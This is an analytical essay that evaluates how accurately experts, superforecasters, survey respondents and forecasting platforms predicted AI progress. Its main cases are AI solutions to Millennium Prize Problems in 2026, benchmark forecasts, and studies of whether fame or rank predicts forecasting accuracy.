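Forecasts about AI are easier to judge in mathematics than in radiology or driverless cars, because a proof is either correct or it isn't, and a computer can check one written in a suitable language. In 2024 and 2025, several groups also gave dates or probabilities for much the same achievement, AI solving one of the Millennium Prize Problems. The Clay Mathematics Institute has offered $1 million for each of these seven problems since 2000. By 2025 mathematicians had solved one, the Poincaré conjecture. AI solved two of the other six in the autumn of 2026, which very few people had expected so soon.

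### What researchers expected

The Expert Survey on Progress in AI ran in 2016, 2022, 2023 and 2024, according to AI Impacts' *FAQ*. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) reports the 2023 round, which surveyed 2,778 researchers with papers in leading AI venues. The December 2024 round had over 1,000 respondents who had published at top conferences. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, writes that their median estimate for when AI would solve "an unsolved maths problem, like a Millennium problem" was about 2054. If "like" means that an equally famous problem would do, this target was slightly easier than solving a Millennium problem itself.

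A median date of 2054 implies about a 5% chance of a solution by the end of 2026, if the respondents thought a solution equally likely in each year until one arrived.

*The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) describes monthly surveys of experts, superforecasters and members of the public. One survey asked for the probability that AI would "solve or substantially assist in solving a Millennium Prize Problem in mathematics" by the end of 2027, 2030 and 2040. It ran from 18 August to 15 September 2025 and sampled 277 experts, 58 superforecasters and 1,022 members of the public (LEAP, *Wave 2*, 2025). The experts were 63 computer scientists, 57 AI industry professionals, 60 economists and 97 policy researchers at think tanks.

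The median expert put the chance at 10% by 2027, 20% by 2030 and 60% by 2040. All the groups gave similar answers. For 2030, the experts' median was 20.4% and the superforecasters' was 20.5%, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *A Professional Superforecaster Walks Us Through His AI Progress Forecasts*. Forecasts differed more within the groups than between them. A quarter of the experts put the chance by 2040 above 81%, and another quarter put it below 30%.

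In *Will an AI system solve one of the remaining Millennium Prize Problems*, clearthis and Caracoa asked users of the forecasting platform Metaculus whether this would happen by a shorter deadline, before July 2025. In November 2024, the median forecast of 73 users was a 1% chance. No AI system solved one in that time, so the forecasters were right, but anyone who predicted no change would have been right too.

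### The results of 2026

In mid-May 2026 an OpenAI model disproved the unit distance conjecture, an 80-year-old problem about how many pairs in a set of points can be exactly one unit apart. On 19 July an AI model resolved the Jacobian conjecture, a question from 1939 about when a map defined by polynomials can be reversed. Roytburg (2026) reports in *Mathematicians grapple with a ‘very rapid and very unsettling change’* that others had verified the result by the time Kevin Buzzard, a mathematician at Imperial College London, woke up the next morning.

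A Millennium Prize problem was solved in September. The Navier–Stokes equations describe how fluids flow, and nobody knew whether a smooth flow in three dimensions could break down in a finite time. Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math’s $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems* reports that 10,000 AI agents, directed by mathematicians at OpenAI, found a case in which it does. The effort began on 1 September and OpenAI announced the proof on the 8th, according to Axios' *OpenAI's historic math solution overshadowed by credit controversy* (2026). The controversy concerns unpublished research by outside mathematicians, and it affects who deserves the credit much more than whether the forecasts were too slow.

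Todd writes that by October AI had solved hundreds more important open problems. That month OpenAI's models also proved the local smoothing conjecture, a 1991 problem about how sharply waves can focus, as the company described in *Working with academic communities to build scientific understanding* (2026).

On 20 November Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about how the prime numbers are distributed. He found it with Claude, the company's AI. The proof is 17 million lines of Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step. Lean's community certified it the next day in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). Two weeks later an OpenAI model disproved the smooth four-dimensional Poincaré conjecture, according to GeekRadar's *OpenAI's four-dimensional Poincaré claim hinges on one sphere* (2026). Unlike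 the original Poincaré conjecture, that problem is not on the Clay Institute's list of prize problems.

### Scoring the two surveys

The median forecast in the December 2024 survey was a wait of about 30 years, which was about 17 times too long, since the actual wait was 21 months. Simon and Newell's worst miss of 1957, about theories in psychology, was in the opposite direction, with a predicted wait that was too short by a factor of at least 6.9. The comparison is a little unfair to the survey, because a median is a halfway point, while Simon and Newell said flatly what would happen.

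The LEAP forecasts are harder to score because of the conditions for resolving the question. It resolves as "Yes" only on credible reports from the Clay Institute that AI, or people with substantial help from AI, have found a solution. If AI assisted people, a majority of a panel of five specialists must also agree that its contribution was "original, important, and likely could not have been produced without the AI". The institute's own rules require publication, general acceptance by mathematicians and a wait of at least two years, so a proof published in autumn 2026 can't meet them before autumn 2028.

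Dan Mayland, a superforecaster and co-author of the LEAP study, noticed the two-year rule and gave probabilities of 2% for 2027, 40% for 2030 and 80% for 2040. The table shows the Brier scores that he and the median expert would get under each way of settling the question, with lower scores being better.

| Deadline | Median expert | Score if the proofs count now | Score if Clay has not accepted one by the deadline | Mayland | Score if the proofs count now | Score if Clay has not accepted one by the deadline |
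|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2027 | 10% | 0.81 | 0.01 | 2% | 0.96 | 0.0004 |
| 2030 | 20% | 0.64 | 0.04 | 40% | 0.36 | 0.16 |
| 2040 | 60% | 0.16 | 0.36 | 80% | 0.04 | 0.64 |

On the strict reading, Mayland's 2% forecast for 2027 will score almost perfectly, even though AI solved two of the problems in that period. But the forecast is almost no guide to what he thought AI could do. The 2030 question is uncertain because the institute took more than seven years to award the prize for the Poincaré conjecture. Many LEAP respondents with low forecasts cited the same rule, so some of their apparent pessimism about 2027 and 2030 was about the award process rather than AI's abilities.

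That doesn't excuse the 2040 forecast, because any committee would have had plenty of time by then. The median expert still gave a 40% chance that AI would not help solve any Millennium problem within 15 years, but AI helped solve one after a year.

Metaculus' *When will an AI system, operating independently, solve or determine the undecidability* (2024) has a similar difficulty. In June 2026, three months before the Navier–Stokes proof, the median prediction of its 17 forecasters was December 2035. But they were forecasting a peer-reviewed publication by an AI working independently, and it is debatable whether 10,000 agents directed by mathematicians were independent.

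### What named people said

Demis Hassabis came closest among the eminent researchers. In January 2025 he said that Google DeepMind and a team of mathematicians were close to solving a Millennium problem, later identified as Navier–Stokes, and that the world would see it within "a year or year and a half", which meant by July 2026 at the latest. All six problems were still open then, so the prediction counts as wrong, but the proof arrived only two months later. He was also lucky, because the proof came from a rival's project that took about a week. DeepMind's team had already been working for three years when the LEAP panel discussed it.

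Terence Tao, who won the Fields Medal in 2006, made a more modest forecast. In *Embracing Change and Resetting Expectations* (2023), he wrote that he expected the AI of 2026, properly used, to be a trustworthy co-author in mathematical research. With a few weeks of 2026 left, he will have been right unless "trustworthy" proves too strong a word, and he made the forecast early enough, three years ahead, for it to be useful. Another Fields medallist, Timothy Gowers, suggested in *Rough Structure and Classification* (2000) that computers would transform pure mathematics during the coming century by becoming good at proving theorems. He was right about the direction, but a deadline around 2100 was too distant to be much use for planning.

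Other mathematicians were more doubtful. In June 2025 Martin Bridson, president of the Clay Institute, said that AI was "very far away" from being able to say anything serious about the Millennium problems. He gave no date, so the remark can't be scored, but the events of September 2026 came only fifteen months later. In March 2026, *As AI keeps improving, mathematicians struggle to foretell their own future* (Howlett, 2026) still described proofs on demand as part of a "far-off future". *No, AI Doesn’t Mean the End of Mathematics—at Least Not Yet*, an essay from about August 2026, described AI models as "nowhere near as capable as experienced academic mathematicians". That may have been true, because mathematicians also choose problems, judge other people's work and teach, but it would have left readers badly prepared for what happened in September.

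Eric Schmidt, a former chief executive of Google, is included for comparison. In April 2025 he said that within a year AI would match the best graduate students in mathematics, according to the transcript *Eric Schmidt, CEO of Relativity Space*. By April 2026 AI could solve many problems that would take a doctoral student days, and the unit distance result followed a month later, so "partly right" seems fair. In the same talk he said AI would replace the vast majority of programmers within a year, which was wrong. Straight Arrow News reported that claim in *Former Google CEO predicts AI will replace most programmers in a year*.

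Todd singles out a July 2025 forecast by Schmidt as one of the few to anticipate the progress in mathematics. Gary Marcus called it "pure fantasy". Marcus had been right to bet against the more excited forecasts for 2025, and anyone who doubted Schmidt's forecast about programmers would also have been right. But Marcus's dismissal of the mathematics forecast looked wrong within about fourteen months.

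| Speaker and year | Claim | Deadline | Verdict | Error or present state |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gowers, 2000 | Computers transform pure mathematics by proving theorems | About 2100 | Open | Deadline too distant to be useful |
| Tao, 2023 | AI is a trustworthy co-author in mathematical research | 2026 | Open | Due at the end of December; looks right |
| Hassabis, 2025 | DeepMind and its partners solve a Millennium problem | July 2026 | Wrong | OpenAI solved one two months later (1.1) |
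| *For comparison* | | | | |
| Bridson, 2025 | AI is very far from saying anything serious about the problems | None | Unscorable | Too slow |
| Schmidt, April 2025 | AI matches the best graduate students in mathematics | April 2026 | Partly right | First major research result in May |
| Schmidt, April 2025 | AI replaces most programmers | April 2026 | Wrong | Too fast |
| Marcus, on Schmidt's July 2025 forecast | "Pure fantasy" | None | Refuted, not counted | Too slow |

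### Why most forecasts were too slow

Todd himself underestimated the pace of AI progress. He gave AI a 7% chance of solving a Millennium problem by December 2027, and his account of what went wrong is unusually specific. One of his mistakes was to treat equal percentage-point gains on benchmarks as equally hard. He now thinks a rise from 2% to 4% is as big a step as a rise from 10% to 20%.

FrontierMath is a set of problems that a doctoral student might spend several days on. The best score rose from 2% in late 2024 to about 41% at the end of 2025. Extending that rise in a straight line gives roughly 70% by September 2026. Extending it on the log-odds scale, where the rise is from −3.9 to −0.4, gives about 90%. The actual score was 94%.

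The second method's apparent success depends heavily on the starting point. OpenAI's o3 model had already raised the score to 24% in December 2024. From that point, the straight line gives 53% for September 2026 and the log-odds line 55%, both far too low. Choosing a better scale would therefore have been enough for only some forecasters, while the others needed to expect progress to speed up.

They also did much better over short periods. Epoch AI reports a survey whose median forecast for FrontierMath at the end of 2025 was 40%, and the actual result was 40.7%. Longer-range forecasts were too low. LEAP's median expert expected 75% by 2030 and the median member of the public expected 50%, but AI had passed both figures by September 2026.

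Todd's second explanation is that he didn't trust the trend. Progress had sped up in 2024, and early in 2025 he couldn't tell whether the faster pace would last or fall back. Many of his forecasts ended up about halfway between the faster and slower paces. This is a sensible hedge, but it underestimates progress whenever the faster pace continues.

The third explanation, which has more to do with mathematics, is that many LEAP respondents thought solving set problems and having new ideas were different abilities. One mathematician contrasted the Mathematical Olympiad, where gifted teenagers spend an afternoon on problems that known techniques can solve, with Millennium problems that "can consume entire careers without a solution". Another wrote that AI could get new results by applying known techniques, but only results that top mathematicians would find very easy. Todd had assumed a similar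 gap.

This was a reasonable argument in 2025. AI was solving fewer than 10% of the problems in FrontierMath's hardest tier, and success on exercises doesn't imply success on open questions. But success on open questions followed within months. The respondents with high forecasts gave reasons that have held up better than the appeal to creativity. They pointed out that mathematics is verifiable, so a system can make many attempts and find out which ones work. They also expected improved language models to be enough, especially when combined with tools such as Lean. One of them named the Riemann hypothesis as especially well suited to AI.

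Some respondents relied on base rates. If solutions arrive at random at the historical rate of one in 25 years, the chance of at least one in t years is

1 − e^(−t/25).

Counting from September 2025, the base rate gives 9% by the end of 2027, 19% by the end of 2030 and 46% by the end of 2040. The panel's medians were 10%, 20% and 60%. The first two medians are about what one would forecast for a world without AI. The match is partly a coincidence, because the two-year rule lowered some people's figures and the example of DeepMind raised others'. Even so, the base rate measured how often people had solved these problems, while the question was about machines that had barely been tried on them.

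### Whether closeness to the subject helped

LEAP's computer scientists and industry professionals did no better than its economists, and the experts as a whole did no better than the public. Knowing more mathematics doesn't seem to have helped either. At least two of the respondents who argued for low forecasts were mathematicians, and Bridson runs the institute that awards the prize. People who know how much invention a problem has required may find it harder to imagine a machine providing it. Tao is the obvious exception, but he had forecast a useful collaborator, which is far less than a solver of Millennium problems.

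Mayland, who is not a mathematician, did better than the median for 2030 and 2040. He told the Forecasting Research Institute that Hassabis's statement was the biggest influence on his forecast, and he spent much of his effort deciding whether Hassabis was "a serious person". If he would otherwise have given the panel's 20% for 2030, moving to 40% implies a likelihood ratio of about 2.7. That is a moderate weight to give the head of a laboratory describing his own project. It was too low for mathematics, but it would have been too high for Hassabis's missed forecast about Isomorphic's first drug, made in the same month.

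## AI experts compared with other forecasters

The LEAP panel's experts did no better than the public on the Millennium problems. In 2012, Armstrong and Sotala had reported that experts and non-experts predict similar dates for human-level AI, which seemed to explain the panel's result. If that were right, a leading researcher's predicted date would deserve no more weight than a journalist's.

But the finding depended on the spreadsheet mistake that Sotala confirmed in 2016. Armstrong then re-sorted the predictions by who had made them, with a separate group for people who work directly on artificial general intelligence (AGI), another name for human-level AI.

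| Who made the prediction | Human-level AI 10 to 25 years ahead | More than 75 years ahead |
|---|---|---|
| AI researchers | 27% | 23% |
| AGI researchers | 54% | 8% |
| Futurists | 47% | 20% |
| Others | 13% | 50% |
| All | 36% | 22% |

The groups no longer look alike, but they are tiny. The percentages fit groups of 22, 13, 15 and 8 predictions, and those sizes also reproduce the bottom row exactly. If those sizes are right, the 13% is a single prediction, and AGI researchers would have a lead at least this large over other AI researchers by chance about one time in nine. People who expect human-level AI soon are more likely to work on it, so the AGI researchers may have been optimists before they became experts. The regrouping shows which groups were more optimistic, but it can't show which were more accurate because most of the predicted dates are still in the future.

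*Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), an April review of the field for the research organisation RAND, still repeats the original finding without the correction. Language models did most of the drafting and human researchers checked the facts, but the mistake remained.

Sarma and colleagues add that there is no empirical basis for weighting AI researchers against superforecasters. That is true for forecasts of when human-level AI will arrive, since it hasn't happened and nobody has a track record of predicting it. But some evidence on shorter-range questions about AI had come out seven months earlier.

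### The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament

From June to October 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute ran a contest for 169 people, some of them superforecasters and the others specialists in AI, climate change, nuclear war or pandemics. According to the institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament*, participants had incentives both to forecast accurately and to argue persuasively. The organisers hoped that the two groups would learn from each other, but Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) report in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* that after four months of discussion neither group had materially changed the other's views. This helps with the comparison because the two sets of forecasts stayed distinct.

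Murphy and colleagues cite a 2015 study in which the superforecasters stayed accurate over several years of new questions, so their accuracy was not just luck. Those questions were about geopolitics, however, and skill there may not carry over to AI.

By mid-2025, 38 of the tournament's 172 questions had known answers. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?*, superforecasters and experts answering questions in their own field were almost equally accurate. The most and least accurate groups of participants were only 0.18 standard deviations apart, a gap that chance could easily produce. Superforecasters and experts both did far better than a sample of educated members of the public, who scored 1.82 standard deviations below the median participant, roughly the distance from the middle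 of a class to the bottom 3%.

On questions about AI, the experts' forecasts were more accurate than the other forecasters'. The table gives the probability each group assigned to the actual outcome on three benchmarks and at the International Mathematical Olympiad, where AI systems reached gold-medal level in July 2025.

| Outcome | Domain experts | Superforecasters | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Score on MATH (competition mathematics) | 21.4% | 9.3% | 2.3 |
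| Score on MMLU (exam questions in 57 subjects) | 25% | 7.2% | 3.5 |
| Score on QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 43.5% | 20.1% | 2.2 |
| Olympiad gold | 8.6% | 2.3% | 3.7 |

The averages are 24.6% for the experts and 9.7% for the superforecasters. All four results surprised both groups, but they surprised the superforecasters more.

Each ratio in the last column is a likelihood ratio in the experts' favour. The four outcomes were not independent, because the same rapid improvement in language models led to all of them. If they had been independent, the combined ratio would be the product of the four, 65, which would be strong evidence that the experts had the better view of AI. If they amount to one outcome, the combined ratio is about 2.8, the typical ratio for a single row. The true figure is between the two, and probably much closer to 2.8.

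The superforecasters were more accurate than the experts on climate technology. In 2024 hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 a kilogram, while the superforecasters' median forecast had been $4.50 and the experts' $3.50. Machines that capture carbon dioxide from the air removed 0.01 million tonnes that year, while the superforecasters had expected 0.32 million and the experts 0.60 million. The experts had expected faster progress than the superforecasters in both AI and climate technology. This made their forecasts more accurate on AI, where progress was fast, but less accurate on climate technology, which helps to explain why they clearly led on AI but tied with the superforecasters overall.

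Individual forecasters in both groups failed to beat either simple baseline, "no change" or trend extrapolation. Many questions suited the baselines because they concerned rare events that did not occur or quantities that change slowly, but "no change" would still have missed all four AI results. Taking the median of everyone's forecasts improved accuracy by about one standard deviation. There was weak evidence that the median beat "no change", but it did not beat trend extrapolation.

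### Researchers on particular tasks

The tournament covered few AI questions, but the Expert Survey on Progress in AI covered more. In 2016, 352 researchers estimated when AI would have a 10%, 50% and 90% chance of managing each of 32 tasks, from folding laundry to writing a school essay. Levermore (2023), in *Scoring forecasts from the 2016 “Expert Survey on Progress in AI”*, checked the forecasts six and a half years later. He judged that AI had managed ten of the tasks and that the researchers had expected about nine by then.

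The researchers' median forecasts had a Brier score of 0.19. Someone who knew in advance that AI would manage ten of the 32 tasks, but not which ten, could have scored 0.21 by giving each task a 31% chance. So the researchers had some idea, though not much, of which tasks AI would manage first. When Levermore randomly reassigned the same forecasts among the tasks, the score worsened to 0.31. He did this only once, so the exact figure depends on that particular shuffle.

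Levermore also tested whether the researchers should have been more or less optimistic overall. Multiplying or dividing all their predicted waiting times by 1.5 gave worse scores, of 0.26 to 0.27, and smaller shifts of a fifth also made the forecasts worse. This is a good result for the researchers, because a general shift in either direction would not have improved their forecasts.

The verdicts are open to dispute. A commenter on *Scoring forecasts* thought AI had caught up with bilingual translators, but not with the best transcribers or with champions at StarCraft, a video game at which DeepMind's program beat 99.8% of players. Reversing the verdict on one task that researchers had given a 10% chance changes the score by 0.025, as much as their whole lead over the forecaster who knew only the total.

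In *Through a Glass Darkly*, Alexander compared dates instead of probabilities and was impressed at first. Six of the tasks had come earlier than the researchers' median date and six later. The only result outside the researchers' 90% confidence range was that AI had still not beaten the best human players of Angry Birds.

Alexander then looked at the 2022 survey, in which about 740 researchers answered the same questions. This time nine tasks were achieved earlier than the median predicted date and none later. For eight of the nine, the researchers had given less than a 10% chance of success so soon. ChatGPT came out three months after the survey closed, and Alexander's judges decided it could do five tasks that the researchers had expected to be four to ten years away. The researchers also predicted that AI would play poker at championship level in 2027, although a program had done so in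 2019.

Researchers probably didn't become less knowledgeable about AI between 2016 and 2022. Alexander suggests that many respondents have no model of when AI will be able to do a task, and instead name a wait that sounds reasonable for something hard but not impossible. He points out that in the six years between surveys, the typical predicted date moved three years later. Researchers who always say "about six years" will look accurate if they say it six years before a breakthrough and badly wrong if they say it three months before. The scoring date matters too. Levermore scored the forecasts three months after ChatGPT's release, and if he had done so the previous autumn, the 2016 forecasts would probably have looked too optimistic.

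The wording of a question can also change the answers by decades. In 2016, the researchers' median date for machines that could do every task better and more cheaply than people was 2061. When the question was about every occupation instead, their median date was 2138.

AI experts' forecasts have been least accurate for mathematics. The 2016 respondents expected AI to prove new theorems worthy of the top journals in 2066, and the 2022 respondents expected it in 2037. AI did it in 2026, 40 years before the first forecast and 11 years before the second.

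### Crowds on Metaculus

Users of forecasting platforms are a third kind of forecaster, and many know something about AI. Metaculus reviewed its own record on 64 yes-or-no questions about AI, with 10,497 forecasts from 2,052 users. The users' median forecast had a Brier score of 0.207, where lower is better and always saying 50% scores 0.25. An earlier analyst had called this record close to chance. Metaculus staff replied that a perfectly calibrated forecaster would also score 0.207 if every question had a true probability of 29% or 71%, so the score may reflect hard questions more than poor forecasting.

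Their point is fair, but it also means that Metaculus's 0.207 and the researchers' 0.19 don't show which group forecasts better, because the two groups answered different questions. Metaculus users do have a smaller advantage over a simple formula based on past frequencies when the questions are about AI. Alexander cites an analysis in which that advantage was 0.88 points on AI questions and 1.25 on all questions.

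Metaculus publishes a second forecast that gives more weight to users with better records and pushes the result further from 50%. It scored 0.182 on the yes-or-no questions, a clear improvement on the plain median. On 88 questions with numerical answers, it scored 0.103, slightly worse than the plain median's 0.096. Lower is better on this scale, and a forecaster who treats all values as equally likely scores 0.172.

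The accuracy of a forecast seems to depend as much on the subject of the question as on who answers it. *Takeaways from the Metaculus AI Progress Tournament* (Prieto, 2023) examined 69 resolved questions from a contest with prize money. Overall, the forecasts did not lean towards progress that was too fast or too slow, but they were too low for benchmark scores and too high for computing power and the number of research papers. Prieto doubts whether some of the questions about computing power and papers measure AI progress at all, since one tracked a list of supercomputers that mostly run physical simulations. Still, a forecaster who predicted faster progress on everything would have done better on the benchmark questions and worse on the rest.

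Prieto also looked at an earlier set of questions that Metaculus put to a mixed group of its top forecasters and AI safety experts. Their average score on numerical questions was 1.77, compared with 0.70 in the open contest, where higher is better. We would expect such a gap if selection and expertise help. But only 11 of the group's numerical questions had been resolved, and they were not the same as those in the open contest.

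### Forecasts for 2025 and 2026

In late 2024 and early 2025, 421 people answered a survey about the year ahead. About three quarters said they had some professional or academic experience of AI, mostly five years or less, so they were closer to junior experts than to the public. Half expected machines to outperform human workers at every task by 2030. Epoch AI compared the respondents' median forecasts with what happened.

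| Question | Level when the survey began | Median forecast for end of 2025 | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (machine-learning research problems; a human expert scores 1) | 0.60 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-bench Verified (repairing real software) | 55% | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench (cybersecurity contests) | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld (simple tasks on a computer) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| Yearly rate of revenue at OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
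| Americans who name computers or technology as the country's top problem | 0.4% | 2% | 0.6% |

The benchmark forecasts were good, and the one for FrontierMath was almost exact. The revenue forecast was only about half the true figure, even though the respondents were more excited about AI than almost anyone. The survey's starting figure was out of date, but extending the trend by tripling the correct one, about $6.4 billion, would still have given too low a forecast, at $19 billion. Respondents could also give a range they were 80% sure of, and only 58% of those ranges included the actual revenue. They overestimated public concern by a factor of three.

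Members of the LEAP panel were further off, even on benchmarks. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research and Development* gives their forecasts for LiveCodeBench Pro, a set of competitive programming problems. The median expert expected the best model to solve 14% of them in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. Soon after the survey closed, OpenAI's GPT-5.2 solved 33%.

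In October 2026, Todd reviewed 18 months of forecasts and concluded that superforecasters and the public had underestimated AI progress the most. Experts had also underestimated it, but by less. Only the heads of AI companies had mostly overestimated it, and in Todd's view not by much. Superforecasters, for example, expected OpenAI and Anthropic to reach $90 billion in combined annualized revenue by the end of 2026, but the two had reached $100 billion by July. Most forecasters thought it would take until the end of the year for AI to complete software tasks that take a person three hours 80% of the time, but it did so in April.

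Todd's ranking is less reliable than the tournament's because company leaders did not answer the same questions as the others, and someone had to choose which of their remarks to count. Todd had also argued publicly in March 2025 that human-level AI might arrive by 2030, though he acknowledges his own misses. His rule for company leaders is that what they promise in six months takes six to 18. An error of up to 12 months is small, but at the upper end the wait is three times as long as predicted. By the same measure, Simon's 1960 claim about machines doing all human work was wrong by a factor of at least 3.3. The leaders of 2025 look more accurate than the pioneers largely because they predicted over much shorter periods.

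The groups' forecasts for the wider economy hardly differed. Most forecasters expected no large effect on GDP or employment by now, and there hasn't been one.

### Better informed or more bullish?

When progress is fast, a forecaster can be more accurate than others by knowing more or by expecting more progress on everything. The tournament's four AI results look a lot like the second. On the log-odds scale, the experts' forecasts were higher than the superforecasters' by 1.0 for MATH, 1.5 for MMLU, 1.1 for QuALITY and 1.4 for Olympiad gold. Adding about 1.2 to each of the superforecasters' forecasts would have given figures close to the experts'.

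Whether such a lean pays depends on how often the predicted advances happen. Suppose one forecaster gives a probability a to each of a series of events and another gives b. If a share p of the events occurs, their average Brier scores are

a² + p(1 − 2a) and b² + p(1 − 2b),

which are equal when p = (a + b)/2. With the averages of 24.6% and 9.7%, that is 17%. The experts' higher forecasts therefore score better if more than about one in six such advances arrives on time. In the early 2020s many more than that did. In the 1960s and 1970s, when the predictions of Simon, Minsky and Good were all failing, the superforecasters' caution would have won. The four results can't settle how often the experts' optimism misleads them, because all four are cases of fast progress.

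Most of the other evidence also suggests that experts' forecasts lean in one direction. The climate specialists were also more optimistic than the superforecasters, which made their forecasts less accurate. In Epoch AI's review, people who expected human-level machines by 2030 gave higher benchmark forecasts than the rest but were slightly less accurate, by a margin that chance could easily explain. *Summary of posts on XPT forecasts on AI risk and timelines* notes that the tournament's AI experts gave earlier dates for several AI milestones and a higher chance of very large economic growth. Their milestone forecasts have done well so far, but growth on that scale has not yet appeared in the statistics.

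The best evidence of real knowledge is Levermore's finding that the 2016 researchers' forecasts were much more accurate than the same forecasts shuffled. Optimism alone can't explain the difference, because shuffling doesn't change the overall level of optimism. But the 2022 survey showed little sign of such knowledge. Alexander found a correlation of only 0.1 to 0.2 between the order in which researchers expected AI to master tasks and the actual order. In both surveys, researchers expected Angry Birds to be among the first tasks mastered.

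An AI researcher in 2022 may have been optimistic because they had watched models improve steadily with size. Superforecasters who thought the progress was hype lacked that knowledge, but anyone can get much of it by plotting the trend. For a benchmark score a year or two ahead, it makes sense to start from the trend and check it against the median expert forecast. On adoption, prices and public opinion, there is little reason so far to prefer AI experts to good generalists.

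The gap between experts and superforecasters may also be changing. *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (Forecasting Research Institute, 2026) reports that both groups raised their expectations of AI's impact between the summer of 2025 and the spring of 2026. If superforecasters now lean the same way as the experts, a slowdown in AI progress would leave both groups' forecasts too high.

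The tournament's next batch of questions will be settled in 2030. One is whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will have said by then that AGI exists. The experts gave this a 9% chance and the superforecasters 1%. If he has said so, the result will favour the experts by nine to one, but if he hasn't, it will favour the superforecasters by only 1.09 to one, since both groups thought he probably wouldn't.

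## Whether fame, rank and citations go with accuracy

AI researchers have forecast benchmark scores somewhat better than generalists. But how much weight a Turing Award winner's prediction deserves also depends on whether distinguished experts forecast better than their less distinguished colleagues. Hardly anyone has tested this on predictions about AI. The best tests involved political experts and academic economists, and in both groups the distinguished members did no better than the rest.

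### Fame among political experts

Philip Tetlock began the longest test in the 1980s. It covered 284 experts and some 82,000 predictions, according to Marquette University Law School. Collins explains in *Expert Political Judgment* that participants divided ten points among three possible outcomes, such as economic growth below 1.75%, between 1.75% and 3.25%, or higher. The 82,000 predictions are therefore probably about 27,000 answers with three probabilities each.

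Tetlock then looked for characteristics that went with accuracy. According to Overcoming Bias' *Foxes vs Hedgehogs*, none of the background factors had a statistically significant effect, including education, years of experience, an academic post, access to classified information and fame. Fame had the largest effect, with better-known experts doing slightly worse, and the Marquette account calls it the only consistent predictor. But because the effect wasn't significant, it is safer to conclude that fame didn't help than to treat it as a sign of lower accuracy.

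An expert's style of reasoning mattered more. Using the philosopher Isaiah Berlin's terms, Tetlock called experts who explain most things with one big theory "hedgehogs" and those who draw on many ideas and qualify what they say "foxes". The table uses Tetlock's measure of accuracy, on which higher is better and the average expert scores zero.

| Forecaster or method | Score |
|---|---|
| Hedgehogs | −0.025 |
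| Random guessing | −0.01 |
| All experts | 0 |
| Foxes | 0.015 |
| Cautious extrapolation of each case's own trend | 0.035 |
| Statistical models fitted to past data | 0.07 |

Foxes scored 0.04 better than hedgehogs, but the best statistical models outscored the foxes by a larger margin. Even someone who could tell foxes from hedgehogs would have done better to extrapolate the trend than to rely on the foxes.

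Tetlock writes in *The problem with punditry* that hedgehogs make more mistakes than foxes but get more hits on Google, because confidence attracts the media. The experts most given to forecasts of boom or doom were badly overconfident. The optimists gave rosy ten-year scenarios a 65% chance, and 15% of them came true. The pessimists gave bleak scenarios a 70% chance, and 12% came true. If every forecast gave exactly those probabilities, the Brier scores were about 0.38 and 0.44, much worse than the 0.25 they would have scored by always saying 50%.

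In Bet On It's *Tackling Tetlock*, the economist Bryan Caplan objects that Tetlock picked hard and controversial questions, which makes experts look worse than they are. That is a good reason to doubt the claim that experts in general barely beat chance. It matters much less for the comparison between famous and obscure experts, since both groups faced hard questions. A bigger problem with applying that comparison to AI is that television producers choose pundits, whereas scientists receive prizes from other scientists.

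### Rank and citations among economists

*Predicting Experimental Results* (DellaVigna and Pope, 2017) used measures of distinction that are closer to a scientific prize, namely each forecaster's academic rank and how often other scholars had cited their work. Nearly 10,000 online workers first pressed the "a" and "b" keys alternately for ten minutes, under 18 different incentives. For example, some earned a bonus for every 100 points, while others had to wait for their money or heard how their peers had done. DellaVigna and Pope then gave 314 academics the results for three of the incentives and asked them to forecast the other 15. Of these academics, 208 gave complete forecasts. DellaVigna and Pope looked at the full results only after they had collected the forecasts.

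Assistant professors, the most junior of the three ranks, made slightly smaller errors than associate and full professors. When DellaVigna and Pope divided the experts into three groups by citations, the least-cited group was the most accurate. Famous professors spent as long on the survey as the others, and adjusting for effort left the result unchanged, so rushing does not appear to explain it. Having written a paper on a particular incentive did not help either, and the estimate was precise enough to rule out an improvement of more than about 5% of the average error. In the abstract of the version published in 2018, DellaVigna and Pope report only that rank and citations do not correlate with accuracy, which is the more cautious reading.

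Perhaps everyone in the sample already knew so much that extra distinction made no difference. The results for less experienced forecasters support this. The 147 PhD students did about as well as the professors, and ranked the incentives by effectiveness slightly better. Undergraduates, business students and online workers made larger errors, mostly because they consistently underestimated effort. So training helped up to a point, which people seem to have reached before they finished their doctorates.

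DellaVigna and Pope asked the academics which kinds of forecaster would do best, and the academics wrongly predicted that highly cited experts would be more accurate. Anyone who chooses a forecaster by asking scientists which experts they respect is likely to make the same mistake.

Accuracy on one forecast predicted accuracy on the others better than reputation did, although it was less useful for identifying the best academics than the best students. The average of all the academics' forecasts was more accurate than 96% of the academics were individually, and averaging just five of their forecasts greatly improved accuracy. A policymaker would therefore do better to average the forecasts of five ordinary professors than to look for the most eminent one.

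DellaVigna and Pope acknowledge that the forecasts took a few minutes each and concerned an artificial task. The experiment had also already finished, whereas someone who predicts human-level AI must also judge what other people will invent and pay for. But there is no obvious reason why citations would be a better guide to forecasts about AI than to forecasts of experimental results.

Scientists have also forecast the outcomes of replications, in which one team repeats another's experiment to see whether the result holds. DellaVigna and Pope cite two large projects, from 2015 and 2016, in which forecasts for replications in psychology and experimental economics correlated with the outcomes. Neither project systematically tested whether some kinds of expert did better than others.

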